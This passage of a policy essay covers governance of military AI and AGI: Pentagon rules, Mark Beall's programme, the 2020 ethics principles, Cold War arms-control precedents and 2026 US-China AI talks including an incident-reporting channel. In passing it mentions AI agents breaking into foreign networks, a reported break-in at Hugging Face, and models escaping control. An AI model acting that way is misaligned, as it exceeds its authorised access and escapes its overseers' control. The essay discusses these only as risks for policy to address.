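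Repeated small requests may work better than one ambitious section. Congress has added requirements this way to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2024 NDAA required a briefing whenever the department changed the directive, the 2025 one added yearly reports, and the 2026 one requires notice within 30 days when the department waives its rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and approved its own rules for such weapons. The committee emphasised human judgement but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Getting safety rules through a defence committee may depend partly on including language that encourages adoption.

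### Do the parts of Mark Beall's programme conflict?

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wants to use nearly all these methods at once. Beall, in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to people working on AI, distinguishes two races. One is between the United States and China for economic and military power. The other is humanity's struggle to survive the arrival of superintelligence. He wants the United States to win the first without causing a disaster in the second, and his programme has three parts:

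- **Protect:** tighten export controls and security at AI developers, limit the release of powerful model weights, strengthen missile defence, and fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project.
- **Promote:** get AI to troops much faster, build power plants and data centres, and sell American AI around the world. He wants the Defense Department to be "twice as lethal at half the cost".
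- **Prepare:** test models for loss of control in classified programmes, watch for foreign AGI projects, seek a treaty with China, and plan for possible nationalisation.

Some of these proposals are easy to combine. More alignment research would help with both races, and the government could learn from secret testing when a treaty had become urgent.

Faster adoption is harder to combine with careful testing. Beall wants the Pentagon to do in months what used to take years, and in days what used to take months. He sees the obstacles as bureaucracy, but officials who rush to remove them may remove the tests too.

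The two races also use the same equipment. A data centre built to serve soldiers and businesses can be used to train a more dangerous model the next year, and revenue from worldwide sales pays for the training. Beall could answer that a treaty would stop only the most dangerous development and leave ordinary competition alone. Such a treaty would need a limit, such as an amount of computing power or a list of forbidden capabilities, and he doesn't propose one.

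Beall's approach to China has a similar tension. Missile defence may deter an attack on American data centres, but it may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to act without fear of retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences partly because of this concern. But a country sometimes gets a better treaty by negotiating from strength, which seems to be what Beall has in mind.

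Officials can also accept only the parts of a package they like, and the advocate who offers it has little control over which they choose. By late 2026 the Pentagon had embraced faster adoption, but its known spending on alignment was nowhere near the scale of the Manhattan Project, and AICRAFT guaranteed only nine weeks of engineering. Beall would not regard this as his programme.

### What happened to the 2020 ethics principles?

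The Pentagon's AI ethics principles are a good test of how long a gain can last. The department adopted them in February 2020, as Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel with members from technology companies and universities, consulted experts for over a year and drafted the principles.

The five principles are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This last principle is close to the message Baum was taking to officials in 2018.

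The principles gained support for several years. In CDAO's *Responsible AI*, the Pentagon calls itself the first military in the world to adopt such principles. A plan for putting them into practice moved AI governance from a three-star group to a four-star council, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*. American officials then built on the principles in an international declaration on military AI.

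Hegseth's January 2026 strategy broke sharply with earlier policy. Defense One (2026) reported that it doesn't mention ethical use and casts suspicion on the idea of AI responsibility. In a speech that month, he kept the phrase "responsible AI" but redefined it around "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely". Security and accuracy overlap with the old principles of reliability and traceability, but the new definition leaves out the ability to switch a system off.

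But he did not repeal the principles. GAO found in October 2026 that they still underlie the department's approach to responsible AI, but that follow-through is weak. Officials told the auditors that projects don't always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so even a small share of exceptions could involve many systems.

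The principles formally survived two changes of president, but their influence depended on who was in charge. More than six years after their adoption, GAO was still recommending that the AI office decide who does what in its forum on responsible AI and how often it should meet. Section 1533 makes "compliance with ethical principles" part of the law until at least 2030, which is harder for a secretary to ignore than a policy. But Congress didn't say which principles, so Hegseth or a successor could try to satisfy the law with his own definition.

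## Can rival militaries be engaged together?

An officer who fears what a rival is building has a reason to ignore even sound warnings about AGI. Talking to both sides at once might weaken that reason. The United States and China have made a few commitments about how they use AI in war, but no known agreement between them limits how either country develops AGI.

### How talks could reduce the pressure to race

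Only governments can commit their countries, and they do so in official talks, which diplomats call Track 1. In unofficial talks (Track 2), scientists, retired officers and other private citizens discuss ideas that their governments haven't accepted and can later disown. A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline or a notification rule, that lowers the risk that rivals will misread each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages had taken hours to arrive.

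Talks can reduce the pressure to race by changing what each side expects the other to do. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three. Suppose officials put that chance at 20%, and talks then raise it:

| Chance that the rival holds back | Value of holding back | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
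| 20% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Talks that raised the chance to 30% would not reverse the decision, but raising the chance slightly further would. A hotline might not raise it at all, because it doesn't show whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous model, though it could still stop an accident from starting a war.

### Pugwash and the test ban

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as private individuals, though the Soviet scientists needed their government's permission and could report back to it. The meeting was the first of a regular series.

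One of their clearest contributions concerned a ban on nuclear tests. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would pass off underground explosions as earthquakes, and Soviet leaders feared that foreign inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic stations that would record tremors without a foreign crew. That December Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept such stations, along with two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted at least seven, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

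The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could largely detect from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years.

The sealed station made monitoring easier to accept because it measured one thing and revealed little else. An AGI agreement would need something similar for data centres, such as a device that detects whether thousands of chips are working on a single training run without revealing the model or its data. No such device is known to be ready for use between rivals. Without one, governments could follow the 1963 example and limit only what they can see from outside, such as the number of very large data centres.

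Pugwash scientists also argued from 1964 that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when President Johnson raised it in 1967, but his government accepted limits on missile defences in 1972. It is hard to say how much credit Pugwash deserves. Even if it deserves a lot, eight years may be too long to wait for an agreement on AGI.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

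American and Soviet warships used to harass each other by steering close and aiming their guns, and aircraft from each side flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers collided with the USS *Walker* on two successive days. The two navies negotiated rules to prevent such incidents, and their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and signal their intentions, and it banned simulated attacks. The navies exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the rules could not settle political disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the countries disagreed about the right of passage.

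Neither navy had to give up a ship, and captains could see whether the other side was following the rules. Countries can't observe each other's AGI development this way. A comparable agreement would need to define an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, and require both countries to keep technical records that let them work out what happened. It would also need regular meetings between people who understand those records.

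### Sharing the idea of a lock

In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly because the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. The Soviet Union developed its own controls, but it is unclear whether the speech influenced them.

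A country gave up little by putting locks on its warheads, because they protected it from rogue officers and thieves whatever its rival did. The locks were no easier to verify, since an outsider can't tell whether a warhead has one. But the United States could benefit from Soviet locks without a treaty or inspections.

The equivalent for AGI would be a safety method that each state wants for its own systems, such as a better way to keep an AI agent inside its test environment. But better control might lead a state to build a more dangerous system sooner. Sharing safety methods can also reveal secrets. In the 1990s Chinese nuclear scientists reportedly asked for American help with locks, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about warhead design.

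### Unofficial work on AI

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, held a workshop in 2018 on AGI and cooperation between great powers. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, lists 51 participants, including Leung and Baum. Most came from AI safety groups, universities and technology companies. The paper lists none as representing a government or a military, and none under an institution in mainland China, although one worked at a university in Hong Kong.

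The report recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes problems, so that rivals would have experience and working arrangements to draw on later. For militaries, it suggested detailed discussions and personal exchanges, and raised the question of whether a race for capability could become a race for security, predictability and control. It also warned that an American who defines good AI as AI that respects human rights may not make much progress with a Chinese official who understands human rights differently.

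A later project involved at least the American military. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave the project $100,000, and a fund it advised gave another $100,000. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a 2023 workshop for the project. Participants included serving and retired senior officers, officials from the Defense and State Departments, and experts from AI companies.

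CNAS had found that a 2014 agreement between the United States and China seemed to define military vessels in a way that left out uncrewed ones. A drone boat could therefore cause a crisis that the existing rules didn't cover. The participants discussed several possible additions:

- a signal or marking that shows how autonomous a machine is;
- areas where neither side would use autonomous systems;
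- a promise that armed autonomous systems would fire only if fired upon;
- ways to share the results of accidents and near-accidents;
- special limits on autonomy in systems that can carry nuclear weapons.

They then played out a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030. Each group imagined how it would develop if the countries had already adopted certain measures. CNAS treated remotely piloted and autonomous machines as one category because they differ in their software, which a rival can't check from a distance. This problem would be much worse for AGI.

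One workshop participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all previous work on them. This was encouraging for the project, but it also shows how little preparation there had been. The workshop is not known to have led to any agreement between the two countries, and the measures concern weapons rather than the development of AGI.

Some unofficial dialogues do include Chinese experts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began talks on AI and national security in 2019, led by John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In March 2024, prominent Western and Chinese researchers meeting in Beijing went further by addressing AI development itself. They proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statement doesn't bind any government, but negotiators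 could use it as a draft.

### Official US-China commitments up to September 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that the United States sent some of its best AI policy experts, while China sent specialists on America who knew almost nothing about AI. She concluded that AI was probably not yet a priority for the Chinese government.

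President Biden and President Xi made a more specific agreement in Lima that November, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept, since neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement included no inspections, and a person could still order a launch because of a false warning from an AI system.

The next step came out of trade negotiations. In September 2026, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

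*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' announcements were almost identical, except that the American one used the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one used "AI". Neither announcement promised to slow development. Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

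China has generally wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that the new arrangement is closer to the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments would like to avoid these dangers, whoever is ahead in AI.

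### What the incident channel would need

A channel is useful only if governments learn about incidents in time to report them. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel.

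Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website or network in either country could trigger a warning. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met that test. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, met by something like an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

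A warning could prevent retaliation for an accident, but a government could also claim that its deliberate attack was an accident. The receiving government would want technical evidence, which might expose the sender's methods. Triolo expects the channel to last only if the two sides can protect such information.

Rival militaries would also have to be willing to talk during a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to establish a habit of talking before an emergency.

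### What has happened since the announcement

By 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting up the channel, and he did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). There is no known later public evidence that either country has used it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. He called this one of the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, which was more general, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control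 (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

The commitment Bessent described is wider than the 2024 one because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. A person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", and nobody has said which operations count as major. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

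Officials planned the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no deadline or format, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. If that dialogue begins, it could be a way to bring Russia into the 2024 commitment on human control.

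### Using AI in war and developing AGI

None of the official measures limits the development of AGI:

| Measure | Effect on the use of AI | Effect on its development |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Keeps a human decision before nuclear use | None |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Could explain an AI accident before it causes a war | Might bring warnings about accidents in training |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | No limits announced | Might spread better testing |
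| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Requires human involvement in major operations, by the American account | None |

The US-China dialogue comes closest to addressing AI development. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Better tests could reveal a dangerous model sooner, but neither government has promised to stop training a model that fails them.

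An agreement on using AI in war could succeed fully and still leave both countries racing to build AGI. Armed forces can largely make such an agreement by themselves, since they command the weapons. A limit on AGI would also have to bind private companies and their chip suppliers, so defence ministries could not put it in place alone. Their support might still be necessary, because they could otherwise persuade their governments to reject the limit as too dangerous.

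### The problem of verification

The most common objection is that a country could break an AGI agreement without being caught. Toner says American diplomats remember a 2015 deal in which Xi promised President Obama that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets. She says the consensus is that the theft resumed within months.

Inspections could help, but the odds depend on how much equipment a forbidden project needs. Suppose a country has 50 data centres large enough for such a project, the work takes six months, and inspectors visit five different sites at random during that time. If the project uses one site, they have a 10% chance of visiting it. If it needs ten, the chance of visiting at least one is

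1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%.

This assumes that the inspectors know about all 50 sites and recognise the forbidden work when they see it. Large projects would be much easier to catch than small ones, so an agreement would become harder to enforce as training became cheaper. A government that waited for perfect verification might miss the period when inspections were easiest.

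Some measures don't need inspections, because a country has its own reasons to lock its weapons or to report an accident before a rival retaliates. These measures cannot stop a race, but countries can adopt them without much trust.

### Who is in the room

Unofficial talks often leave out the people who would have to carry out an agreement. The 2018 workshop had no listed military participants. CNAS invited American officers, but participants in an American exercise can only guess how the PLA would react. Even the new official dialogue began under trade negotiators.

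Scientists can still influence governments, as Pugwash showed, and private citizens can explore concessions that a serving officer couldn't discuss. The armed forces also talk to each other directly. American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. Later that month they reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Those meetings would be a natural place to discuss the gap CNAS found in the rules on uncrewed vessels.

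Military talks can stop when relations worsen. Toner notes that China suspended talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. She thinks China treats talks as a bargaining chip because the United States usually wants them more. Unofficial dialogues may continue when official ones stop, though a government can still refuse to let its citizens attend.

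### Leaks and lost time

Discussing AI safety can also reveal capabilities. If American experts explain which test exposed a model's ability to build weapons, their Chinese counterparts learn something about what the model can do. Talks could also draw Chinese leaders' attention to AGI, which Toner thinks they took less seriously in 2025 than people in Silicon Valley did.

Negotiators can reduce the danger by sharing the result of an accident without the code, or a general testing method without the test questions. They would have to decide what to share case by case, as American officials did with locks for nuclear weapons. Refusing to share anything is also risky, because a Chinese model that escapes control could harm Americans too.

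China might also use negotiations to gain time while it catches up. That is a strong objection to an American pause during the talks, but a weak objection to the talks themselves. The dialogue has not visibly slowed the United States, which tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent has also said that American laboratories must keep their lead.

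An actual limit on AGI would be harder to negotiate. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would keep its lead, so Chinese officials might see the offer as an attempt to make that lead permanent. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would probably want something in return for stopping, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of AGI. American officials would then have to decide whether a safer race was worth giving up some of their advantage.
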